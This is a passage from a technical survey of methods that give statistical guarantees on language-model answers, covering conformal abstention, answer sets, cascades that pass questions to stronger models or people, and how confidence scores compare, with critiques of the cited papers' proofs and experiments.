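$$\Pr(\text{the system returns a set, and the set has no acceptable answer})\le\varepsilon.$$

Shahrokhi and colleagues express this as set coverage of at least 1 − ε by treating an abstention as the set of all possible answers. In practice, this limits the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions on which the system returns a set with no acceptable answer. It doesn't limit the share of returned sets that miss. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini and a 10% target, the system abstained on 61% of questions and returned a set that missed on 7%, so about 18% of the returned sets missed.

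The proof assumes that questions are exchangeable and that the sampling procedure is the same in calibration and use. It doesn't require an accurate predictor, though a poor one leads to more abstentions. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. For a fair comparison with the original method, the researchers calibrated GPS at stricter levels so that the target level would hold for 95% of calibration sets. For a target of 10%, they used 8.1% with 1,250 calibration problems from MATH and 5.3% with 113 from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

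### GPS against the original method

The experiments ran 100 trials per setting. The original method's abstention rate is the share of trials in which no thresholds passed, and its ranges cover the four versions described earlier. GPS can abstain on individual questions. In the printed tables, the headings for set size and number of samples appear to be swapped, since they would otherwise make sets of distinct answers larger than the samples they came from. With the headings exchanged, the results for the better version of GPS are as follows, each cell giving abstention rate / samples / set size:

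| Dataset and model | Target miss rate | Original method | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 100% / – / – | 16% / 18.6 / 18.5 |
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 1% / 14.8–23.5 / 13.7–14.8 | 3% / 10.9 / 10.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 20% | 95–99% / 23.8–24.9 / 14.2–23.8 | 18% / 23.6 / 21.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 0–6% / 13.7–23.5 / 11.0–13.7 | 0% / 12.7 / 11.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 48–62% / 1.8–3.2 / 1.0–2.3 | 27% / 5.0 / 1.4 |
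| TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 100% / – / – | 17% / 23.1 / 1.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 25% | 8–9% / 5.8–9.1 / 3.1–7.4 | 83% / 20.8 / 1.7 |

GPS helps most when the target is near or below the floor, where the original method declines everything. At looser targets, the two methods return sets of similar size, and GPS often needs fewer samples on mathematics problems.

The last row is an exception. The two versions of GPS have identical results there at every target, even though they use different predictors, so the experiment may contain a mistake. Elsewhere the predictor made a large difference. On MATH with a 15% target, the simpler version, which uses only the probability the model assigns to the question's wording, declined every problem. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B on MATH, neither method answered any problems, even at a 50% target.

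GPS doesn't evaluate the answers it samples, so it can't stop early when the first one is good or remove poor ones. On MATH, its sets contained an average of 18.5 solutions from 18.6 samples. It evidently counted differently worded solutions as different answers, even if they reached the same result. Few people would read 18 solutions to find a correct one, so a developer would at least want to group them by final answer.

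### A sampling budget followed by a filter

SAFER gives every question the same number of samples, then filters the answers. To choose that number, the developer draws up to $M$ samples for each calibration question and, for every budget $s$ up to $M$, counts the questions with no acceptable answer among the first $s$ samples. The system uses the smallest budget whose Clopper-Pearson bound on the miss rate is at most α.

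If even $M$ samples aren't enough, SAFER abstains on the whole task. Like the original method, it abstains on every question or none, so it can't pick out the hopeless ones.

Wang and colleagues prove the bound for a fixed budget but not for one chosen by searching. This gap is harmless because, as with the joint error rate, more samples can never increase the number of misses, so the bound only has to hold at one particular budget.

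The second stage removes answers to which the model assigned a low probability. The developer takes the calibration questions that have an acceptable answer within the chosen budget, and uses conformal risk control to find the strictest filter that removes all acceptable answers from at most a share β of them, with the usual allowance for one extra error. A set can miss either because sampling found nothing acceptable or because the filter removed it. The total miss rate is therefore at most

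$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta=\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta.$$

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%.

Wang and colleagues state that this limit holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, but conformal risk control limits the filter's error only on average. The filter also reuses the questions that determined the budget, so the exchangeability assumed in the proof of conformal risk control holds only approximately. With separate questions for the second stage, the argument supports a weaker guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the first stage's data, the miss rate averaged over the second stage's data is within the limit. To get the guarantee that Wang and colleagues state, a developer could use a Clopper-Pearson bound for the filter too and divide δ between the stages.

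The reported results fit the weaker guarantee. On TriviaQA with OpenChat-3.5 and a limit of 14.5%, the miss rate averaged 13.75% across random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about 31% of test halves exceeded the limit, compared with roughly 12% for a valid 95% certificate, as calculated earlier.

The guarantee applies only if the system finds a budget, but it then covers all questions, including those where sampling fails to produce an acceptable answer. This makes it more informative than GPS's guarantee, which an operator can satisfy by declining every question.

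### What SAFER's experiments measured

Wang and colleagues compared SAFER with TRON, an earlier method that calibrates the number of samples on the assumption that every question can be answered within the budget. On TriviaQA with OpenChat-3.5 and a 3% target, TRON missed on more than 6% of questions, while SAFER stayed within the target. They didn't run the original stopping rule, so there are no figures comparing its set size, samples or abstention with SAFER's. Filtering with β = 10% reduced the average set on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5, but allowed up to ten more percentage points of misses. The filter doesn't reduce the number of samples, because the system has already drawn them.

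The low miss rates depend heavily on lenient correctness rules. One rule accepted an answer if a classifier judged that it and the reference entailed each other. Under that rule, with β = 5%, Qwen2.5-7B's sets missed on only 4.75% of trivia questions. The filter's allowance alone accounts for that figure, even though α was a loose 50%. A single sample must therefore have counted as acceptable on nearly every question. But in the SC-LEC experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 54.7% of TriviaQA questions. The classifier must have accepted many wrong answers, and SAFER's certificate excludes those errors.

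### Sampling one answer from those that pass

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* describes a system that returns a single response or abstains, rather than returning an answer set, but it has the same problem when no sample is good enough. The system draws 20 responses to a question. A second model estimates the probability that each claim in a response is correct, assuming the earlier claims are, and the product of these probabilities is the response's score. The system then picks at random from a pool containing the responses that score at least $\tau$ and an option to abstain.

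The abstention option has a fixed weight $w$, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. If $k$ of the 20 responses pass, the system abstains with probability

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)k/20}.$$

The system abstains with probability 10% if all 20 responses pass, 31% if five pass and 100% if none do. It abstains more often when few responses look reliable, but it also declines a tenth of the easiest questions.

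To calibrate $\tau$, the developer labels all the responses to each calibration question and computes the loss, which is the chance that the system would return a wrong response. If two of five passing responses are wrong, the loss is 27.7%. A stricter threshold that removes one right response raises it to 32.1%, so the loss isn't monotone. The method therefore replaces each question's loss at a given threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. The developer can then use conformal risk control to choose $\tau$.

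The result in the previous section, which would allow $\tau=1-\alpha$ without calibration, only motivates the method. The researchers acknowledge that real scores are far from the exact probabilities it assumes. Their main theorem applies to a calibrated threshold and requires only exchangeable questions and independent samples drawn the same way each time. It neither assumes nor produces calibrated probabilities.

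The theorem bounds the joint error rate, which counts an abstention as no error, on average over calibration sets. It applies to a system that draws the same number of responses per question as in calibration. If the system instead keeps sampling until a response passes, the guarantee holds only as the number of calibration samples per question goes to infinity.

The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B to write 682 short biographies and solve 500 MATH problems. They compared posterior sampling with an earlier method by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto that deletes doubtful claims from a response, but again not with the original stopping rule. Both methods kept the error rate within the target. When at least 60% of responses had to be free of errors, deleting claims left many mathematical solutions without a correct final answer. With posterior sampling, the solutions it returned became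 more likely to be complete as the target got stricter. On biographies, a model judge preferred the shortened texts once abstentions counted as responses, and slightly fewer of the biographies that posterior sampling returned were entirely correct.

### Choosing a method

GPS suits tasks where some questions are visibly harder than others and someone else can answer the ones it declines. It fixes the number of samples in advance, so a server can generate them all at once. If users need a limit on the miss rate among the sets they receive, the developer can freeze the whole system and apply the Clopper-Pearson test to the sets it returns on fresh labelled questions.

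SAFER is the better choice when every question must get a set and the target is well above the floor, particularly for short answers that a person can check quickly. The original stopping rule is also reasonable in that case because it can stop as soon as it finds a promising answer. Posterior sampling is more suitable for a mathematical solution or a report whose parts depend on each other, provided the user can accept a refusal and the operator needs only a joint limit on errors.

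## Cascades to stronger models or people

A system with low confidence in its answer can pass the question to a more expensive model instead of abstaining. A *cascade* is a series of models, usually ordered from cheapest to most capable. Each model answers if its confidence reaches its own threshold and otherwise passes the question on. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the question stays unanswered or goes to a person.

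In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a certified cascade of model judges. Each judge receives a prompt with two responses and predicts which one most human annotators would prefer. A prediction is wrong if it differs from the human majority's preference, so selective risk here means the rate of disagreement with that majority.

### Simulated annotators

Model judges tend to be overconfident about human preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority on 72% of comparisons, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the model five times, each time showing it five choices by one real annotator and asking it to predict that annotator's next choice. The judge picks the response with the higher average probability and uses that average as its confidence.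 If the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.74.

This method reduced GPT-4-turbo's average gap to about 10 points and raised the chance that a correct ruling outscores a wrong one from 64% to 72%. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, that chance rose from 46%, which is worse than guessing, to 63%. With random choices in place of the annotators' choices, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 11 points. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

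### Calibrating one judge after another

The developer calibrates the first judge on human-labeled comparisons, using fixed-sequence testing from strict to loose thresholds. The developer then calibrates the second judge only on the comparisons that the first declined, and the third only on those that the first two declined. With three judges, each test uses a third of δ. If all three certificates hold, the selective risk of each judge and of the whole cascade is at most α.

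The printed proof has the same gap as COIN's, and the fixed-sequence argument again fills it. As with COIN, the search must start at a threshold that accepts enough comparisons, at least 33 for a 10% limit with δ/3 = 3.3%.

Reusing the calibration set causes a smaller problem. The first judge's search stops when a test fails, so the comparisons just below the chosen threshold contain unusually many of its errors. These comparisons then go into the second judge's calibration set. If the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, the second looks slightly worse than it is, which is safe, but if it tends to be right where the first is wrong, it looks too good. The bias should be small because it affects only one step on the list of thresholds, and fresh calibration data for each judge would remove it.

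### Agreement, coverage and cost

The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all now obsolete, with δ = 10% and about 400 to 500 calibration comparisons. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts, while ChatArena and Auto-J contain chatbot responses. The last two columns show GPT-4 with an uncertified threshold, the loosest that met the target on the calibration set.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade coverage | Rulings by GPT-4 | Runs on target | GPT-4 alone, coverage | GPT-4 alone, runs on target |
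|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 56% | 44% | 91% | 58% | 48% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63% | 18% | 91% | 61% | 54% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 43% | 29% | 90% | 43% | 57% |

Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 78% of ChatArena comparisons and 63% of those in Auto-J.

The cascade's agreement is closer to the target than the described procedure should produce. In one ChatArena experiment with an 80% target, the cascade ruled on 78% of comparisons and agreed with people on 80.2% of those. At that coverage, 500 calibration comparisons would yield about 390 rulings. Even a single test at the full δ would require about 83% of those to match people's judgments, so average agreement on new comparisons should also be well above 80%. The experiments may have used a looser rule, in which case their success rates are weaker evidence for the guarantee.

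*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports worse results for judge cascades on TL;DR. With ordinary single-stage calibration, the cascades met their target in only 64–76% of runs instead of the guaranteed 90%. The paper attributes this to risk not falling steadily as confidence rises. But fixed-sequence testing is still valid in that case, so the failures suggest a different search rule or noisy test samples.

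The savings depend on the target agreement level. At 85% agreement on ChatArena, a cascade with one prompt per judge cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4 about everything, counting only payments to OpenAI. It ruled on 61% of comparisons, and each ruling cost slightly more than a GPT-4 call because a comparison that every judge declines incurs the cost of all three. Using five simulated annotators raised coverage by only two percentage points and increased the total cost to 2.8 times that of single GPT-4 calls. At 80% agreement, the single-prompt cascade cost 22% as much as GPT-4 and ruled on 78% of comparisons. Replacing GPT-4 in the cascade with another cheap model reduced the cost to 13% and coverage to 68%.

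### How errors combine

Let $c_k$ be the share of all questions that stage $k$ answers, and $r_k$ the selective risk of those answers. Only one stage answers any given question, so the stages' joint error rates $c_kr_k$ add up:

$$\text{joint error rate}=\sum_k c_kr_k,\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_k c_kr_k}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

The cascade's selective risk is therefore an average of the stages' selective risks, weighted by coverage. For example:

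| | Questions received | Answered | Wrong | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 2% | 4% |
| Large model | 500 | 250 | 40 | 4% | 16% |
| Cascade | 1,000 | 750 | 60 | 6% | 8% |

A cascade's error rate is a weighted average of its judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Jung and colleagues can therefore certify a cascade by certifying each judge, but this requirement is stricter than necessary. In the example, the small model is reliable enough that the cascade meets a 10% limit even though the large model doesn't. A developer who only needs to limit the whole system's error rate can choose both thresholds on a development set, then apply one Clopper-Pearson test to all the answers. With δ = 5%, 60 errors in 750 answers are few enough to certify a 10% limit. However, a user whose question goes to the large model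 still has a 16% chance of getting a wrong answer.

The large model also needs calibration on the questions that reach it, which are harder than average. Suppose it would confidently answer 450 of the 500 questions that the small model keeps, with only 5 errors. Calibrating on all 1,000 questions would then show 700 confident answers with 45 errors, a selective risk of 6.4%. In use, the large model receives only the other 500 questions, and it confidently answers 250 of them with 40 errors, a risk of 16%.

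Calibrating on the remaining questions takes more labels. With δ = 5% split over two stages, certifying a 5% error rate for the large model takes at least 72 answers without an error. The large model answers only a quarter of all questions in the example, so this requires about 288 calibration questions. If the developer later changes the small model's threshold, a different mix of questions reaches the large model, and the large model's certificate no longer applies.

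### Splitting an error budget across stages

Since joint error rates add up, a developer can divide a total limit α into a budget $\alpha_k$ for each stage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, do so with separate data for three steps:

1. The developer tries eight ways of dividing the budget, such as giving more of it to cheaper models. For each, a search finds thresholds that keep every stage within its budget on the first part of the data.
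2. On the second part, the developer picks the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. On the third part, the developer runs the chosen cascade without further changes. Stage $k$ passes if it gives $m_k$ wrong answers to $n_k$ questions and $(m_k+1)/(n_k+1)\le\alpha_k$. The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes.

The theorem bounds the average joint error rate by α, counting the rate as zero whenever a stage fails and the cascade is not used. The proof holds, and the search over thresholds does not invalidate it because the search ends before anyone looks at the certification data.

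An average of this kind gives little information about a particular cascade that has passed. In the experiments, the third stage had an error budget of 5.5% and 384 certification questions, so it could pass with 20 wrong answers. A stage with a true error rate of 7% would pass about one time in ten. Because the thresholds are already fixed, a Clopper-Pearson test on the same data could provide a high-probability guarantee instead. The method also uses different certification questions for each stage, which the proof doesn't require. Using all 1,020 questions for every stage would give each one about three times as much data.

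The guarantee also leaves out some answers that users receive. If every stage declines, the cascade still returns its most confident answer, which the theorem does not count as an error even if it is wrong. All stages declined on only 3 of 300 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on none in the other two datasets.

The table gives error rate and relative cost for each model alone and for the cascade with a budget of 45%:

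| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen3-14B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.3% / 0.66 | 15.0% / 1.10 | 11.7% / 3.14 | 16.7% / 1.29 |
| GSM8K | 45.3% / 0.63 | 13.3% / 1.05 | 8.3% / 3.00 | 24.7% / 1.11 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 58.3% / 0.64 | 30.7% / 1.07 | 25.0% / 3.06 | 35.0% / 1.11 |

GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three datasets. A 45% limit is very loose, and on MMLU even the cheapest model meets it alone. The lowest limits at which the cascade passed were 35%, 30% and 40%.

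On MMLU, the certification statistics for the three stages add up to 41%, while the error rate on test questions was 17%. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, so the certification and test questions were probably not exchangeable. The mismatch was safe here because it made the test error lower, but it could as easily have made it higher.

Separate budgets show which stage fails, but they can also reject a good cascade. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the stages' certification statistics added up to only 18%, but the cascade failed because the third stage gave one more wrong answer than its 3.1% share allowed.

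### A second attempt with web search

The next stage can also be the same model with more information. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a model to judge whether answers to factual questions are right, without showing it a reference answer. The model first judges from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $t_1$, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. The system accepts the second verdict if the uncertainty is at most $t_2$ and otherwise abstains.

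For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to all accepted verdicts together, so reliable verdicts from one mode can offset weaker ones from the other. But the main procedure tries every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration set, up to a million pairs with 1,000 questions. Among the pairs that pass, it keeps the one with the highest coverage. The proof doesn't cover a pair chosen in this way. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and add a version with a union bound, which is valid. With Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a 20% target, coverage was as follows:

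| Dataset | Without web search | With web search, uncorrected | With web search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

At a 10% target, the correction reduces coverage on PopQA from 87% to zero. Without the correction, average error rates were still within every target, though that is only a weak test of the guarantee. Choosing the pair on a separate development set would make the correction unnecessary.

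Badshah and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the retrieved evidence, and on PopQA searching did double the judge's accuracy, from 44% to 88%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, most of the gain in coverage from 5% to 74% came from changing the prompt. A control that used the second prompt with the space for search results left empty reached 57% coverage at the 20% target, although they report that controls without search results reached at most 7%. Searching made the judge less certain on 14–29% of questions, depending on the dataset.

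Search results change over time, so the results used for calibration can differ from those the system sees in use. When the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA were repeated about three months later, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the average error rate stayed within every target and coverage changed by at most six points.

### When low confidence is a poor reason to defer

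Deferring a question is useful only if the next model is more likely to get it right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two fixed models. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second model answer question $x$ correctly, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the second, measured in wrong answers. Keeping the first answer has an expected loss of $1-\eta_1(x)$, and deferring has one of $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. The system should therefore defer when

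$$\eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x)>c.$$

Consider two questions with $c = 0.1$. On the first, the small model has a 40% chance of being right and the large model has a 45% chance. On the second, the small model has a 70% chance and the large model has a 95% chance. A threshold on the small model's confidence defers the first question before the second, but only the second is worth deferring, because only there does the large model raise the chance of a right answer by more than $c$.

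If the second model is equally accurate on every question, the best rule is to defer when the first model's chance of being right falls below a threshold. If the second model is perfect, this is Chow's rule with $c$ as the penalty for abstaining. More generally, a confidence threshold is optimal if the expected gain from deferring falls as confidence rises.

Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to show three situations where a confidence threshold fails. In one, the second model had seen every kind of dog in training but few other images. The threshold sent it difficult pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model. In another, some classes had random labels, so no model could do well on them and deferring wasted computation. In the third, how common each class was differed between training and use.

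The second model's confidence would help, but obtaining it requires running that model. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain using only the first model's output. This improved accuracy in all three situations, though the network sometimes overfitted its training data. A developer can use such a rule in a certified cascade, provided the training data are separate from the calibration data.

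### Cascades tuned without a certificate

Many cascades use thresholds that worked well on past data. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 with such a threshold met its target in only about half of the runs, as one would expect from a method with no safety margin. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied decisions such as whether to allow or block a message. Simple threshold choices also exceeded the target risk in roughly half of their settings, compared with 7.8% for learn-then-test.

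Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tune a cascade that passes questions from a small Llama model to a larger one and then to a human expert. They minimise a weighted sum of the joint error rate, computing cost and referrals to the expert, in which one referral counts a tenth as much as a wrong answer. The system adjusts its thresholds as it runs, but it receives correct answers only for questions it refers to the expert, so it gets no feedback on its confident mistakes.

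The cascade decides whether to involve the expert based on how precisely it can estimate its chance of being right, not on the chance itself. If the larger model is reliably right half the time on some kind of question, the cascade gives that model's answer, even though an expert would be well worth the cost. The cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone on three of four datasets, but not clearly on the fourth, MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Deferring to the larger model brought little or no benefit for its cost on either medical dataset. Fanconi and van der Schaar call for research into guarantees.

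A cascade can also lose its certificate if it changes after calibration. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calibrate thresholds with a procedure from Jung and colleagues. Whenever the strong model answers a question, it also writes advice for solving similar ones, which the system later adds to the weak model's prompt. This reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48%. However, the advice changes the weak model's answers and confidence, so the original calibration no longer applies to it. Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the advice reduces the number of confident errors. Their printed calibration algorithm is also invalid, because it tests thresholds from strict to loose and returns the first that passes, no matter how many failed before it. A developer could restore the guarantee by periodically freezing the collected advice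 and recalibrating with a valid test.

### The last step to a person

None of these certificates accounts for human mistakes. Jung and colleagues treat declined comparisons as abstentions. Badshah and colleagues recommend human review but didn't carry it out, and Fanconi and van der Schaar assume the expert is always right.

In the two-stage example, the models give 60 wrong answers and leave 250 questions for people. If people get 10% of these wrong, the total is 85 errors in 1,000 questions. If they get 30% wrong, the total rises to 135, or 13.5%, well above the 8% selective risk of the models' answers.

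Declined questions are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 ChatArena comparisons. With a 90% target, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons the cascade judged, but only 82% did on those it declined. A single person judging the declined comparisons would therefore disagree with the majority about 18% of the time, while the limit for the models was 10%. The true rate is probably higher than 18%, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

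To certify the complete service, a developer can treat people as the last stage. The reviewers who will do the work answer the calibration questions that reach them, and a more reliable source, such as a panel of experts, checks their answers. The rule from Jitkrittum and colleagues also applies to this stage, so a referral makes sense only if a reviewer improves on the model enough to justify the cost.

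That cost can easily exceed the cost of the models. Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $15 an hour. At 63% coverage, 370,000 of every million comparisons go to people. If each comparison takes one minute, getting one opinion on each costs about $92,000, and each additional percentage point of coverage saves $2,500. An operator who pays for human review may therefore save more by adding a stronger model at the end of the cascade than by using a cheaper one at the start.

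## Comparing confidence signals

Every certified system needs a confidence score, and developers have dozens to choose from. As with conformal abstention, any score gives a valid certificate if the calibration is valid, but with a poor score the system declines to answer more questions.

The developer must finalize the confidence score before calibrating. A score trained on the calibration labels partly fits those labels, so it separates right from wrong answers better on the calibration set than on new questions. Trying several scores on one calibration set requires the same kind of correction as trying several thresholds.

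### Overall ranking and strict targets

Researchers usually compare scores by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. A perfect score reaches 100% and a random score 50%. AUROC gives every pair equal weight, but coverage at a strict target depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Suppose a model gives six right answers (R) and four wrong ones (W), and two scores rank them from most to least confident:

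| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | W | R | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | 75% |
| Score B | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W | R | R | 67% |

Score A orders 18 of the 24 right-wrong pairs correctly, and score B only 16. This comparison treats the ten answers as the whole population, so it needs no safety margin. At a 10% error target, a system using score A can't answer anything, because the highest-scoring answer is wrong and the error rate never falls below one in seven. With score B, it can give four answers, all correct. At a 20% target, score A allows more answers than score B, seven compared with five.

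### Families of signals

*Token probability* scores use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, and *perplexity* corrects its bias against long answers:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th of $N$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11 at any length. These scores also pick up uncertainty about wording, since a model that is sure of a fact may still hesitate between two ways of stating it.

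For *self-evaluation*, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is right. One version, P(True), compares the model's raw scores for the next tokens "True" and "False". If the score for "True" is higher by $z$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a difference of 2 gives 88%. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

*Agreement among samples* includes the match counts described earlier. Gui and colleagues used graph-based versions, for which they generated 20 answers to each question and measured the similarity of every pair. One such measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The *degree* score (Deg) is high for an answer that resembles most of the others. The *eigenvalue* score (EigV) uses the eigenvalues of the graph to estimate how many different answers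 the samples contain.

COIN uses *semantic entropy* as its score for open questions. Ten samples grouped by meaning into sets of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80. The entropy is calculated from all the samples for a question, so it is the same whether the system returns an answer from the group of seven or the group of one.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states, the vectors of internal activations, as input. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on the state just before the answer begins, so the system can abstain without generating anything. They trained a *correctness probe* on labels to predict whether the answer will be right, and an *entropy probe* to predict whether semantic entropy will be high, which requires no correctness labels.

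A *fine-tuned correctness predictor* is a copy of a language model trained to judge whether an answer is right. Developers usually train it with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

### The record of agreement scores

Agreement scores have done well in broad comparisons. In 2024, Gui and colleagues trained their predictor on one signal at a time, using 2,000 labelled trivia questions. Two graph-based scores that used Jaccard similarity gave the highest power, while self-evaluation was among the weakest signals. The researchers labelled answers by word overlap with the reference, which may favour scores also based on word overlap. But Jaccard scores also came first for chest X-ray reports, where the labels came from extracted findings.

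*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, grade-school mathematics and programming tasks. Deg and EigV performed best overall, but the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models had lower uncertainty scores, so a threshold calibrated on a small model shouldn't be reused for a larger one.

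### Mistakes that a model repeats

Agreement among samples can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Suppose all ten samples agree on a right answer for 30% of questions and on a wrong answer for 6%. Even with the strictest threshold, the model then answers 36% of questions and gets one in six of those wrong, so no threshold on this score can meet a 10% target. A valid method therefore declines every question, as conformal abstention did with match count on TriviaQA.

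Drawing more samples helps only with mistakes that the model makes less consistently. A wrong answer with a probability of 90% appears in all of 10 samples 35% of the time, but in all of 50 samples only 0.5% of the time. At a probability of 99.9%, it still appears in all 50 samples 95% of the time.

Phillips and colleagues found such mistakes in Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA. Many answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, and some of these were wrong. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The researchers therefore combined entropy and probe in a logistic regression with two inputs. They tested four small models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). The AUROC on TriviaQA was:

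| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

The comparison focused on selective risks of 15% or less. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone brought Llama's risk into this range at useful coverage. For Qwen, adding the probe lowered the risk at higher coverage. For Gemma, the entropy probe and the combined scores performed about equally well in this range. On BioASQ, Ministral's risk with entropy-based scores fell to 15% only at trivial coverage. Adding the correctness probe lowered the risk and brought error rates on new questions closer to strict targets.

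On BioASQ, the combined score had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy (79.1% compared with 81.1%), but its risk-coverage curve was closer to the ideal, with an excess area of 0.114 compared with 0.132. Both differences are within the noise, as each test set had only 150 questions. At 20% coverage, which is 30 questions, a risk of 15% would correspond to four or five errors. The researchers also set their thresholds without a safety margin, so some of the excess errors at strict targets come from the calibration rather than the entropy scores.

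Adding a probe can also make a score worse. On MedicalQA with Ministral, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 77.2%, the probe 56.9% and the combination 62.8%. The researchers trained the combination on the same questions as the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination probably relied on it too much. They acknowledge this bias but describe it as mild. Training the combination on questions the probe has not seen would remove the bias.

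Questions that invite popular misconceptions are a hard case for agreement scores. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of such questions, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* reports an AUROC of 44% for semantic entropy with Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than chance. P(True) reached 70% on TruthfulQA but only 50% on Natural Questions. Semantic entropy likely does worse than P(True) on TruthfulQA because the model repeats common misconceptions consistently but can sometimes recognise them when asked.

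Self-evaluation fails when the model repeats its mistake while checking the answer, and a second model may make the same mistake. In an example from Badshah and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B, acting as judge, accepted this as "a well-documented fact". It rejected the answer after a web search returned Johnny Depp's name instead. Evidence from outside the model, such as search results or a formal proof, can expose an error that several models share.

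### What trained predictors add

Badshah and colleagues also compared three scores for deciding when to accept a judge's verdict. The simplest was the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "True" and "False". The others were a probe and a LoRA predictor, both trained to predict whether the verdict was right. Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, with a web search when it was uncertain. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted at targets of 5% and 10%:

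| Dataset | Entropy | Probe | LoRA predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% / 63% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 70% |
| NQ-Open | 0% / 2% | 0% / 7% | 2% / 28% |
| PopQA | 0% / 87% | 31% / 82% | 71% / 94% |
| HotpotQA | 0% / 4% | 0% / 2% | 2% / 44% |

At the 10% target, the LoRA predictor raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. It gave the highest coverage in every case except TriviaQA at 5%, where only entropy gave nonzero coverage. The probe often did worse than entropy, so training on labels doesn't guarantee an improvement.

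These figures come from the uncorrected search over pairs described in the previous section, so they are not certified. With the correction, entropy's coverage at the 10% target is at most 1% on every dataset. The paper gives no corrected figures for the trained scores.

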